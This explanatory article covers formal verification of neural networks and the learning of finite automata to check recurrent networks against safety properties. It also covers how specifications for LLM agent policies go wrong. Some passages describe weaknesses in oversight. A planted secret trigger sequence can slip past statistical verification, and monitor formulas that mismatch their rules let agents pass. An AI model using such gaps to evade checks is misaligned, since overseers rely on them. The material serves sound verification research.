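# Writing specifications for neural network verification, and which safety properties are regular languages

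## What does it mean to verify a neural network against a specification?

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish whether a trained neural network has a stated property. The network is treated as a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Training sets the function's parameters by fitting them to examples, so no programmer writes down the rule the network computes, and a good fit to the examples guarantees nothing about other inputs. After training, verification tries to determine whether the network satisfies a specification, which is a requirement written in a language with exact meaning so that a program can check it.

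### The verification problem

Most specifications for networks have two parts. A precondition P picks out the inputs that matter, and a postcondition Q states what must be true of the outputs. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the verification problem as deciding whether the following is true:

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

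An input for which P holds and Q fails is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the claim. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a toy case. The function adds 1 to its input, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, and the postcondition is that the result is at most 1. The input 0.1 gives 1.1, so the property fails. ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, is a more serious case. It is a network that models an aircraft's collision-avoidance controller, and one of its nine original properties requires that it never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

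Suppose the postcondition in the toy case is relaxed to "at most 1.1", so that there is no counterexample. A tester could try a million values of x and see every one pass, but infinitely many values below 0.1 would remain untested. Adding 1 to both sides of x ≤ 0.1 gives x + 1 ≤ 1.1, which proves the property for all of them. Verifiers use the same kind of reasoning for much larger functions. Some translate the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it, while others pass a whole set of inputs through the network at once and track bounds on the possible outputs.

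The difference matters because requirements usually apply to inputs outside the data. The most studied requirement is robustness, which means that small changes to an input should cause only small changes to the output. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this requirement covers inputs that are in no data set.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines soundness and completeness for a verifier that can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Either is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, because there are no counterexamples to find when the property holds. It is not sound,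 because it may miss a counterexample that exists.

A verifier that is both sound and complete can take a long time to run. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), exact decision is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so no known algorithm stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows. Networks of more than a few million neurons remain difficult in practice. Soundness also normally concerns an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas computers round, and the order of operations changes the result. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but misbehave in particular hardware and software environments, and these networks misled all the verifiers they tested.

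The field's annual contest treats a wrong answer as much worse than an inconclusive one. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and none for an "unknown" or a timeout, and it loses 150 for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a valid counterexample.

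Each problem in that contest gives the tool a specification, a network and a time limit. The tool could not work out the specification itself because, as Albarghouthi argues, nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly. People therefore have to choose which properties to demand.

### Runs, languages and automata

So far, each input has been a fixed-length list of numbers. Text, protocol messages and a software agent's actions are sequences that can be any length, and specifications for them need a different vocabulary. The standard definitions come from automata theory, and *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic* (Straubing and Weil, 2010) gives a compact account of them.

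A software agent for customer service might handle requests by choosing among five actions: login, logout, read (open a customer's record), approve and refund. These five names form the alphabet, which is a finite set of symbols. A run is a finite, possibly empty sequence of symbols from the alphabet, such as "login read logout". Automata theorists call this a word, and some authors reserve "run" for the sequence of states that a machine passes through while reading it. A language is any finite or infinite set of runs.

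The company's policy allows reads only while logged in. As a specification, the policy is a language, the set of all runs that obey it. This set includes "login read logout" but not "login read logout read". It is infinite, so it can't be written out as a list and needs a finite description.

One such description is a regular expression. It starts from single symbols and combines them with three operations: union (this or that), concatenation (this followed by that) and iteration, written with a star (this repeated any number of times, including none). Write I for any one of the actions login, read, approve and refund, which keep a logged-in agent logged in, and O for any one of logout, approve and refund, which leave a logged-out agent logged out. With + for union and ε for the empty run, the policy becomes

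(O + login I∗ logout)∗ (ε + login I∗).

The regular expression matches any number of harmless logged-out actions and complete sessions, possibly followed by one last session that is still open. A regular language is one that some regular expression describes.

The other description is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine with a finite set of states, including one initial state and some accepting states. A transition function gives the next state for each state and symbol. The automaton reads a run one symbol at a time and accepts the run if it finishes in an accepting state. Its only information about the symbols it has already read is its current state.

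Three states are enough for the policy: *out*, *in* and *violated*. The automaton starts in *out*, where login leads to *in*, read leads to *violated*, and the other three actions change nothing. From *in*, logout leads back to *out*, and the other actions change nothing. No action leads out of *violated* because the policy is a safety property, which means no later action can repair a violation. The accepting states are *out* and *in*.

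The automaton rejects the run "login read logout read". It goes from *out* to *in* at the login, stays there for the first read, returns to *out* at the logout and ends in *violated* at the second read. If the run had stopped one action earlier, the automaton would have ended in *out* and accepted it.

The automaton specifies details that the English sentence leaves open. Under it, the agent starts logged out, and a second login during a session is harmless and doesn't require a second logout.

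Regular expressions and finite automata describe exactly the same languages, a result known as Kleene's theorem, but they do not describe every language. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual examples: "some number of a's followed by some number of b's" is regular, while "some number of a's followed by the same number of b's" is not, because no fixed number of states can keep an unbounded count.

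### From a network to an inclusion

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence by applying the same computation at every position and passing its internal values on to the next. For a sequence of n symbols, one can picture it as n copies of the same network in a row. Suppose the company has trained one, called R, to screen the agent's logs. R takes a run and outputs 1 if the run looks acceptable and 0 otherwise.

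Seen from outside, R does what an automaton does: it sorts runs into two piles. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, accordingly define the language of the network, L(R), as the set of all runs for which R outputs 1. If A is the policy automaton and L(A) the set of runs it accepts, then "the network meets specification A" becomes

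L(R) ⊆ L(A),

which means that every run the network accepts is a run the policy allows. This is the verification problem again, with the precondition "the run breaks the policy" and the postcondition "the network outputs 0". If R outputs 1 on "login read logout read", that run is a counterexample.

The check is for inclusion rather than equality because equality would require L(R) to be regular. Khmelnitsky and colleagues expect that to be rare, since recurrent networks can generally recognise more than finite automata can. Their example is a network that recognises valid XML, a text format in which opening and closing tags must nest correctly. The set of valid documents is not regular, but one can still check that the network accepts only documents in which every opening tag has a closing tag of the same name somewhere after it. This weaker condition is regular. Inclusion also suits the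 logs, since there may well be good reasons, unrelated to reading, for R to reject a run, and a policy about reading should not treat such rejections as violations.

This inclusion check detects only runs that the network wrongly accepts, not runs it wrongly rejects. A network that rejects every run has an empty language, so it meets every specification of this form. To require that R accept certain runs, one writes an automaton P that accepts exactly those runs and checks L(P) ⊆ L(R) instead.

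Inclusion between two languages can be checked mechanically when both are given by automata. Suppose R has learned a cruder rule than the policy, one that allows reading after any login, and that its answers exactly match those of an automaton B. B has the states *before* (no login yet), *after* and *refused*. Login leads from *before* to *after*, and read leads from *before* to *refused*. Once B reaches *after* or *refused*, it stays there. B accepts in *before* and *after*. The check must determine whether L(B) is included in L(A).

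Inclusion fails exactly when some run is in L(B) but not in L(A), so the check searches for such a run. It needs an automaton for the complement of L(A), which contains the runs outside L(A). Swapping the accepting and non-accepting states of A produces this automaton, in which only *violated* accepts. The swap works because a DFA ends every run in exactly one state. Automata that allow several next states for the same symbol must be made deterministic first, and Straubing and Weil show that this can increase the number of states exponentially.

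The next step is to build the product, an automaton whose states are pairs of one state from B and one from the complement of A. It reads a run in both machines at once and accepts only if both accept. The starting pair is (*before*, *out*). A login leads to (*after*, *in*), a logout from there to (*after*, *out*), and a read from there to (*after*, *violated*), where both machines accept. The search has found the counterexample "login logout read", so inclusion fails. Only five of the nine pairs can occur.

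If R had learned the policy correctly, B would be a copy of A. The two halves of each pair would then always match, so only three pairs could occur, and the two machines would never both accept in any of them. Checking these three pairs would cover every run of every length, whereas a tester would have to try 9,765,625 runs to cover length ten alone. The procedure always ends because there are finitely many pairs to visit, and it is sound and complete for two automata.

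A recurrent network's state, however, is a list of numbers, and there are far too many possible lists to enumerate, if that number is finite at all. A verifier can give R any run and see whether the output is 0 or 1, but it cannot pair R's states with those of A. It could sample runs at random, as Khmelnitsky and colleagues do for comparison, but finding no counterexample would show only, at a chosen level of confidence, that violations are rare among runs drawn that way. Their own method, property-directed verification, learns a finite automaton from the network's outputs and runs the inclusion check on this surrogate instead of the network.

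## How does property-directed verification work, and what did its tests show?

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and its name. The method's central idea comes from black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis had developed for finite-state systems whose inner workings the tester cannot see. *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2021) added tests of robustness, and the 2022 journal version added a comparison of sampling techniques. All three versions share the same core method, which builds on L*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987.

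### How L* learns an automaton

L* constructs a DFA for a regular language that nobody has written down. It needs a "teacher" that can answer two kinds of query. In a membership query, L* submits a run, and the teacher answers whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, L* submits an automaton, and the teacher answers whether it accepts exactly the runs in the language. If it does not, the teacher must also supply a run on which the automaton is wrong.

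Learning a DFA is much easier when the learner can choose its queries. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, note that finding the smallest DFA for a fixed set of labelled examples is NP-hard. With a teacher to answer its queries, L* finds the smallest DFA in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

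L* keeps the answers in a table. Each row stands for a run read so far, each column for a possible continuation, and each cell records whether the two joined belong to the language. If two rows have the same entries, no continuation tried so far separates them, and L* treats them as one state. Two runs x and y are equivalent if, for every continuation z, xz and yz are either both in the language or both outside it. L* relies on a classical theorem that the number of classes of equivalent runs equals the number of states in the smallest DFA, as *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification* (2025) explains in its account of automata learning.

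L* proposes an automaton only once its table is closed and consistent. The table is closed if extending any state's run by one symbol gives a row that matches an existing state. If no state matches, L* adds a new one. The table is consistent if any two matching rows still match after the same symbol extends both. If they do not, L* adds a column that separates them.

A recurrent network can serve as the teacher for membership queries, but equivalence queries are an obstacle. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network of a simple standard kind, whether the network accepts at least one run. The proof shows that these networks can simulate probabilistic finite automata, for which the same question is undecidable. Checking L(R) ⊆ L(A) is at least as hard, because when A accepts nothing, the check amounts to deciding whether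 R accepts anything. A verifier for such networks therefore has to give up soundness, completeness or guaranteed termination.

### The loop

Property-directed verification (PDV) replaces the equivalence query with an exact check on automata and a statistical check on the network. It repeats these steps:

1. L* sends membership queries to the network R until its table yields a hypothesis automaton H.
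2. The program checks whether L(H) ⊆ L(A), using the product construction for two automata.
3. If the inclusion fails, the check returns a run that H accepts and A rejects. The program tries this run on R. If R accepts it, the program stops and reports a counterexample. If R rejects it, H was wrong, and L* uses the run to correct H.
4. If the inclusion holds, the program samples random runs and looks for one that R accepts and H rejects. L* uses any such run to correct H. If a sample of the prescribed size contains none, the program stops and reports "property satisfied".

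A can be the customer-service policy, which allows reads only while logged in. Suppose R follows this policy except for one planted fault: it ignores every logout that comes after an approval made while logged out.

L* starts with the empty run and the five runs of one symbol. R rejects only "read", so the first hypothesis has two states and accepts exactly the runs that contain no read. That is a poor description of R, but every run without a read obeys the policy, so the inclusion holds and the program starts sampling. Say the sample turns up "approve login read". The policy allows this run and R accepts it, but H rejects it, so L* adds the run and its initial parts to the table. A further read now separates the empty run from "approve login", so L* also adds a column for "read":

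| Run so far | R's answer with nothing added | R's answer with "read" added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | reject |
| read | reject | reject |
| approve | accept | reject |
| approve login | accept | accept |
| approve login read | accept | accept |

There are three different patterns, so the second hypothesis has three states. L* determines where a logout leads from the logged-in state by extending "approve login". The fault affects this session, so R accepts "approve login logout read", and H therefore treats every logout as if it had no effect. The inclusion check fails and returns "login logout read", which H accepts and the policy forbids. When the program tries this run on R, R rejects it because no approval came before the login, so the violation exists only in H.

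L* uses the run to separate sessions that follow a logged-out approval from all others. The third hypothesis has five states and matches R exactly. This time the inclusion check returns "approve login logout read", R accepts it, and the program reports a genuine counterexample. Sampling contributed only one run, which was harmless. R had already accepted the forbidden run while L* was filling in the table for the second hypothesis. Comparing membership queries with the policy would have saved a round, but the published algorithm does not do this.

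### What each verdict guarantees

A reported counterexample is certain, because the program has found a run that R accepts and A rejects. The verdict "property satisfied" is statistical and means that a run drawn from a chosen distribution has a probability below ε of violating the property. The chance that an unrepresentative sample leads to this verdict wrongly is at most γ, so the confidence is 1 − γ. By default, the program draws a run by picking every symbol with equal probability and stopping at each point with a fixed probability p, which gives an average length of 1/p − 1.

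The sample only compares R with H, but the guarantee also covers R's violations of A. Because H satisfies the specification, it rejects every run that A forbids. If R accepts such a run, R and H disagree on it, so violations cannot be more frequent than disagreements between R and H.

The required sample depends on how one calculates it. The plain sampling algorithm in the paper calls for ln(2/γ)/(2ε²) runs. With the values in the main experiments, ε = γ = 5·10⁻⁴, this comes to about 16.6 million. (The preprint has ε and γ the wrong way round in this formula, and the proof in the journal version still does. Here the two are equal, so the number is the same.) For PDV, Khmelnitsky and colleagues used an optimised formula,

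(1/ε) · (ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) · ln 2),

where n is the number of earlier equivalence checks. The first check then needs about 16,600 runs, and each later one needs about 1,400 more than the one before.

The optimised formula requires fewer runs because PDV only has to find one disagreement if the rate of disagreement is ε or higher, whereas the plain bound is for estimating that rate to within ε. At such a rate, the probability that N runs find no disagreement is at most (1 − ε)^N, which is below e^(−εN). The formula chooses N so that this probability is at most γ/2 in the first check, γ/4 in the second and so on, which keeps the total probability of a miss below γ however many rounds the loop takes.

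The loop may also never end. If L(R) is not regular, no hypothesis will match it exactly, and L* can keep producing larger automata. Khmelnitsky and colleagues say they cannot hope for the loop to terminate in every case, and they set a time limit in their experiments.

Even when the loop ends with "satisfied", a rare violation can remain. Suppose R obeys the policy unless a run begins with one particular sequence of 20 actions, after which it accepts everything. With five equally likely symbols, a random run begins with that sequence with a probability of at most 1 in 5²⁰, or about 1 in 95 trillion. An ε of 5·10⁻⁴ allows violations in up to 1 run in 2,000, so the faulty network is well within the guarantee. A sample of 16,600 runs, or even 16.6 million, will almost certainly miss the fault, and L* is no more likely to find it if shorter runs show no sign of it. Someone could create this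 situation deliberately by planting the sequence as a secret trigger.

Choosing queries more cleverly would not remove the problem. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that a sound verifier that can only query a model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. This is because a network with a single faulty run gives the same answers as a correct one until the verifier tries that run.

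### Random automata

For their main experiment, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated 30 random DFAs with up to 30 states over five symbols. For each one, they trained a recurrent network on runs it had labelled, and they kept only networks with more than 95 percent accuracy on the training set. They then derived 138 specifications and compared PDV with two simpler methods. Plain sampling tests random runs against A. Extract-then-check learns an automaton that approximates R as well as possible, then compares that automaton with A. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit.

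| | Plain sampling | Extract-then-check | PDV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 92 s | 444 s | 21 s |
| Specifications with a violation found | 122 | 30 | 109 |
| Average length of counterexample | 111 | 7 | 11 |
| Average membership queries | 286,063 | 3,701,916 | 28,318 |
| Average states in final automaton | none learned | 319 | 26 |

PDV found more than three times as many violations as extract-then-check, with less than a hundredth of the queries. This supports the method's main idea that a rough approximation of the network is often enough to reveal a violation, while a good approximation of the whole network takes many queries.

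The tests do not show how PDV compares with the best extraction methods, because they used a version of L* that answers equivalence queries by random sampling. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav had proposed a more elaborate method in 2018, which Adriaensen and Maene summarise. It divides the network's internal state space into regions and treats each region as a state of a second automaton. The program compares this automaton with the hypothesis from L* and checks the network's output where they conflict, then either corrects the hypothesis or divides a region further. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that even when the two automata agree, they may both be wrong about the network.

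Plain sampling took more than four times as long as PDV, and its counterexamples were ten times as long, which makes them harder to interpret. But it found violations in 13 more cases, so PDV missed at least 13 violations. If the average of 21 seconds covers all 138 attempts, at most four can have reached the time limit, so at least nine of the misses ended with "property satisfied". This is consistent with the theorem, because violations rarer than ε do not contradict the verdict. "Satisfied" therefore does not mean that no violation exists.

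Plain sampling, by contrast, was good at finding violations but too slow to certify their absence within the ten-minute limit. Its averages imply roughly 3,100 queries a second, and at that speed it would complete about 1.9 million of the 16.6 million runs that its bound requires.

The number of violations PDV finds also depends on how the program draws its runs. In the journal version, Khmelnitsky and colleagues repeated the PDV experiment on a slower machine with a five-minute limit. PDV found 94 violations with the default distribution. It found 109, in less than half the time, when it used the hypothesis automaton to draw both runs the automaton accepts and runs it rejects. It found only 30 when it searched for runs on which the network's output was close to the threshold between accepting and rejecting. Khmelnitsky and colleagues attribute the low count to their scoring function, which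 did not direct the search towards likely mistakes. Changing the distribution also changes the guarantee, because ε then limits how often violations occur among runs drawn from the new distribution.

### From one counterexample to a faulty loop

A learned automaton can help find related mistakes from a single counterexample. In one case, PDV found the counterexample *abcee*, and reading *abce* in the learned automaton led back to the same state. This loop suggested that the network might make the same mistake after any number of repetitions of *abce*. When tested on 1 to 100 repetitions followed by *e*, the network wrongly accepted every sequence.

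They then automated the search. For each prefix of a counterexample, the program finds the state that the prefix reaches in the product of H and A and looks for loops that start there. It inserts each loop 1 to 100 times and tests the resulting runs on the network. If more than 20 of these runs are violations, it reports a "faulty flow". This happened for 81 of the 109 counterexamples. The customer-service example also has such a loop, since any number of logouts can occur between "approve login" and "read". The violations found by testing are confirmed, but extending the pattern beyond 100 repetitions is an extrapolation.

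For someone repairing a network, a loop is more informative than a random run of 111 symbols. It suggests which part of the history the network tracks wrongly and provides a family of examples for further training or testing.

### Robustness as a regular language

The same loop can check robustness, given a distance between runs. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two runs of equal length differ. The Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one run into the other. The neighbourhood of a run w with radius r contains all runs within distance r of w. It is regular for both distances, because an automaton only has to track how much of w it has matched and how many changes it has used, and both numbers are bounded. The neighbourhood of any regular set of runs is also regular. If R accepts w, robustness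 means that R accepts every run in the neighbourhood, so the check is again whether one language is included in another.

Whether that requirement makes sense depends on how distance is measured. The policy allows "login read", but deleting the login leaves "read", which the policy forbids, so a network that is robust to such edits would be wrong. In their tests on a communication protocol and a model of an e-commerce website, Khmelnitsky and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a dummy symbol that has no effect and measuring distance only by the number of dummies inserted.

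The tests also included two simple languages with variants of the Hamming distance. The trained networks reached 100 percent accuracy on all four languages, and every method reported them to be robust. The tests therefore compare speed but give little evidence of how well PDV finds adversarial examples, which are small changes that flip the network's answer. On the two simple languages, PDV took 15.7 seconds on average, while two methods based purely on sampling took 24.0 and 32.5 seconds. Sampling was faster for runs shorter than about 30 symbols. On the protocol and the website, sampling took longer as the runs got longer, while PDV usually took between 10 and 20 seconds.

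The published guarantee is weak here because the definition still measures errors among random runs in general. If w is a run of 50 symbols over a two-letter alphabet, a random run has at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of falling within a Hamming distance of 5 from w. The experiments set ε to 0.01, so for such a w every network meets the definition, even one that rejects every other run in this neighbourhood. A useful guarantee would have to measure errors within the neighbourhood, where the two competing methods drew their samples.

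### Contact sequences

The last experiment used data on who met whom in hospitals, schools, workplaces and other settings. An infection can pass along a chain of people only if their meetings took place in the right order. The authors trained seven networks to recognise such chains, with an average accuracy of 99 percent on test data. The specification was weaker because it ignored the times and required only that each person in the chain had met the next at some point.

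All seven networks violated the property. PDV needed 0.41 seconds on average and plain sampling 0.48, so the property made almost no difference to speed here. Extract-then-check took 656 seconds. PDV's counterexamples always consisted of two people, while those from plain sampling had 13 on average and 71 in one case. The authors conclude that the networks had learned wrong contacts or overlooked real ones. Length may also be a factor, since the training chains had lengths between 5 and 15, and a chain of two was shorter than any the networks had seen.

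### Later work

Later research has focused mainly on better ways of learning the automaton and on newer kinds of network. *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues, combines automata learning with conformance testing, using the current model to guide the choice of test runs. Mayr, Yovine and Visca developed a variant that treats the property itself as a black box.

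Adriaensen and Maene applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They trained single-layer transformers on seven small regular languages over two symbols. For six of the languages, the method recovered exactly the intended machine from 17 of 18 networks. On the seventh, parity (the set of runs with an odd number of ones), the transformers failed to generalise to longer runs. In such cases extraction tends to run out of time and return a large automaton. They also found that transformers trained only on valid runs do not learn "garbage states", the states that a machine enters after an irreparable error. The policy's *violated* state is one of these, so a network that has seen only permitted behaviour may have nothing that corresponds to it.

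Agarwal and colleagues use weighted automata, which suit models that produce probabilities because they assign each run a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. They show that a recurrent computation can exactly reproduce the attention step of a one-layer transformer, and they approximate that computation with a weighted automaton. Their procedure builds a table of the model's outputs for every pair of a beginning and a continuation up to a chosen length. The table grows exponentially with that length, so extending the method from one layer and short runs to a working language model would be hard.

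Large alphabets are also an obstacle for L*, because it has to try every symbol from every state. This is easy with five actions but not with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Khmelnitsky and colleagues mention very large and infinite alphabets as future work and suggest using automata that can store and compare data values.

### Where the specifications came from

The authors made the 138 specifications from the automata that had generated the networks' training data, so nobody had to work out what a network should do. For each specification, they turned some of an automaton's rejecting states into accepting ones, so that it allowed everything in the training language and some other runs. Networks that had learned their training languages perfectly would have met all 138 specifications, so every violation was a learning error.

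This is a reasonable way to test a search algorithm, because it supplies many specifications and a known correct answer. The other requirements were just as easy to obtain, since a program can compute a neighbourhood from a run and a distance, and the contact specifications came from the same records as the training chains. Somebody did have to think up the paper's requirement for XML tags, but it appears only as an illustration. In practice, there is usually no automaton behind the training data to copy a specification from, and a developer who had one could often use it instead of the network.

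## Why is writing the specification hard, and is it the costliest step?

People train a network when they have examples of what they want but cannot write down the rule behind them. The training set therefore serves as a partial specification, which gives the right answers for a finite list of inputs and leaves all others open. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) survey the properties researchers have stated for such networks. They conclude that where a network imitates human perception, a formal specification is "very hard, if not impossible" to write.

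Even the task and the training set together don't determine what counts as good enough. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, compares two programs that find stop signs in images and could use the same algorithm and training data. One collects pictures for a training set, and people check its output. The other works inside a self-driving car. In Berry's example, the collector returns 400 of 1,000 images, including 190 of the 200 that show a stop sign. It finds 95 percent of what it should, but more than half of its output is wrong. That is acceptable for the collector, because checking 400 images is quicker than searching 1,000. A car with the same error rate would keep stopping for signs that aren't there, and other drivers would run into the back of it.

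Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, suggest avoiding this problem by specifying the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, an engineer can require a self-driving car to keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, without defining what a pedestrian looks like. Similarly, the customer-service policy from the earlier sections, "no reads while logged out", is about the agent's actions, so nobody has to define what it means to understand a customer's message. The agent still has to understand the message, and the policy can't be used to judge whether it does.

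### One sentence, many automata

Requirements about actions are easier to write, but the English versions leave a lot unspecified. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that blocks a language model's tool calls when they break a formal rule. In one example, taken from a benchmark for customer-service agents, the agent must confirm the user's identity, by email or by name and zip code, "before proceeding with any task".

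To turn this into an automaton, replace login in the agent's alphabet with confirm, which stands for a successful identity check. The other actions are still logout, read, approve and refund. Three states are enough: *unconfirmed*, where every run starts, *confirmed* and *violated*. A confirm leads from *unconfirmed* to *confirmed*, nothing leads out of *violated*, and the other two states accept. Any action not mentioned below leaves the state unchanged. At least three automata of this form fit the sentence:

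- **Once ever.** A read, approve or refund in *unconfirmed* leads to *violated*. After one confirmation, the agent may do anything for the rest of the run.
- **Once per session.** The same actions lead to *violated*, but a logout also leads from *confirmed* back to *unconfirmed*.
- **Once per refund.** Here "task" means paying out money. Only a refund in *unconfirmed* leads to *violated*, and a refund in *confirmed* leads back to *unconfirmed*, so each refund uses up one confirmation.

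They disagree on short and ordinary runs:

| Run | Once ever | Once per session | Once per refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| confirm read logout read | accept | reject | accept |
| confirm refund refund | accept | accept | reject |
| read confirm refund | reject | reject | accept |

The sentence fits 28 different automata, all with the same three states. They differ on which actions count as tasks, whether a logout cancels a confirmation, and whether a task uses up a confirmation. There are seven ways to choose at least one task from read, approve and refund, and two answers to each of the other questions, which gives 7 × 2 × 2 = 28 combinations.

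Kamath and colleagues illustrate the rule with a formula for a single tool, which retrieves the details of an order. Before calling it, the agent must have successfully looked up the user's ID by email, and the order must exist and belong to that user. As printed, the formula is stricter than the English rule because it doesn't accept a name and zip code, but it is also narrower because it covers one tool and not "any task". Whoever wrote the formula also had to think of a condition that the English rule doesn't state, that the confirmed user owns the order. The addition is sensible, because otherwise customers could confirm their own identity and then ask about a stranger's order.

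Rewriting the English can answer some of these questions. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark of the same kind, requires authentication at the start of the conversation and allows only one user per conversation. If a run covers one conversation and nobody logs out partway through, "once ever" and "once per session" are the same rule. The policy requires authentication even when the user has already supplied a user ID. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on how agents find the right tools, contains a broadened version of the retail policy that allows general product lookups without authentication. It also lets an agent that receives a user ID or order ID look up the account or order without a separate identification step. An agent that begins by looking up an order from its number breaks the *τ²-Bench* policy but obeys the *TRACER* version, although "authenticate the user first"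 could well summarize both.

### What automatic checks can find

Automatic checks can find some mistakes in a specification even when its author's intent is unknown. Rozier's *Specification* (2016) reviews these checks, called specification debugging or sanity checking. It describes them for formulas in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "until" for the order of events, but they also apply to automata.

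A specification is too weak if it allows runs its author wants to forbid, and too strong if it forbids runs the author wants to allow. A program can recognise only the extreme cases, where the specification allows every run or forbids every run. For example, if someone marks *violated* as an accepting state by mistake, the automaton accepts every run, so every network satisfies the specification. The universality check detects this by searching for a path from the initial state to a rejecting state and reporting an error if there is none. The emptiness check searches for a path to an accepting state. If there is none, the specification forbids every run.

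Rules that make sense separately can contradict each other, so Rozier recommends checking each rule, its negation, and the combination of all the system's rules. Suppose the company adopts the "once ever" rule and then adds that the agent must read the customer's record before confirming an identity, so that it can compare the customer's answers with the record. The agent then can't read a record before confirming an identity or confirm an identity before reading a record, so the only runs that obey both rules consist entirely of logouts.

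A plain emptiness check on the combined automaton would still pass, because the empty run breaks neither rule. The empty run satisfies every safety property that allows any run at all. If a run contains no irreparable violation, neither do its initial parts, and the shortest of these is the empty run. To expose the contradiction, the company has to add a third requirement for something it wants to be possible, such as "at least one refund". The check then fails, because no run satisfies all three requirements.

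Vacuity is a different fault, in which a system meets a specification for a reason unrelated to the author's concern. Suppose the "once per session" automaton has a transition for an action named logout, but the software's action is named sign_out and the automaton ignores unrecognized names. Confirmations then never expire, and an agent that reads records after every sign_out passes the inclusion check. A vacuity check looks for parts of the specification that could change without affecting the verdict. For automata, it can search the product of the system and the specification and list the transitions that no accepted run of the system uses. If the system is correct, transitions into *violated* should be on that list, but the author should be suspicious if the transition from *confirmed* back to *unconfirmed* is there too. Some vacuity checks need only the specification, but Rozier notes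 that these miss many errors.

A specification can also be free of contradictions but impossible to meet, because the agent doesn't control everything that happens. Suppose every conversation must include a refund, and no refund may come before a confirmation. A confirmation followed by a refund satisfies both rules, but the agent can't satisfy them if the customer can't prove who they are. A realisability check treats the specification as a game in which the customer chooses some of the moves and the agent chooses the others, and it tests whether the agent has a strategy that works whatever the customer does. If the specification is a finite automaton, a program can check this by working backwards from the states where the agent has won or lost. For formulas in linear temporal logic, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, as Rozier reports, although researchers have found faster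 methods for restricted classes of formula. The check matters for systems that act. A network that only sorts finished logs has no opponent, so for any specification there is some way of sorting that meets it.

Coverage checks look for behaviour that the specification leaves out. Rozier points out that researchers have proposed several definitions of coverage and that measuring each is a separate research problem. A crude check for automata lists the symbols that never change the state. For "once per refund", these are read, approve and logout, so this automaton lets an agent open every record in the database without confirming anybody's identity. The company would have to say whether it intended this.

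A larger omission is easy to miss because it concerns what the agent should do, not what it must avoid. In the experiments in *CaMeLoT* (2026), which checks agents' plans against temporal-logic rules, developers set the security policies before the user makes a request. A plan can obey all of them and still fail to do what the user asked. In one example, the user wants the agent to look for suspicious transactions, but the policy covers only where a new password may come from. An optional stage tries to extract further requirements from the user's request.

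### What they cannot find

None of the three identity automata is empty, universal or impossible to meet, but each accepts a different set of runs, so at most one can match what the company meant. The checks can't identify which ones are wrong because they don't take the company's intention as input. A program can help narrow the choice by computing a short run that one candidate accepts and another rejects, such as "confirm refund refund", but a person has to decide whether to allow it.

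Even in published work, it is easy to write a formula that doesn't match its English requirement. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) lists four English requirements with a formula for each. One requirement is that an agent that has read untrusted content must get reconfirmation before it sends anything. The printed formula omits the read and forbids any send before a reconfirmation. It therefore accepts "reconfirm read send", which the English forbids, and rejects a lone "send", which the English allows because no untrusted content has been read. The paper's test used a minimal violating run for each requirement and a compliant run for comparison. It did not reveal the mismatch, because the automaton classified all of these runs correctly. With this formula, "read send" fails and "read reconfirm send" passes, as they should.

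Kamath and colleagues give another example, a policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their formula, which they describe as a faithful translation, accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card", so by itself it would allow a refund to a card that doesn't exist or that belongs to somebody else. The refund tool may well catch such cases, which would make the formula harmless, but a reader can't tell that from the formula alone.

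Even a correct formula can fail if its symbols don't match the right events in the system, as in the sign_out example. *SpecGuard* (2026) derives formal specifications from descriptions of programming tasks, translates the tests separately and tries to prove that the two conflict. In an audit of 99 wrong verdicts, 20 percent came from specifications that were incorrect or too narrow, and 69 percent came from the step that matches the specification to the translated tests.

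### Is specification the bottleneck?

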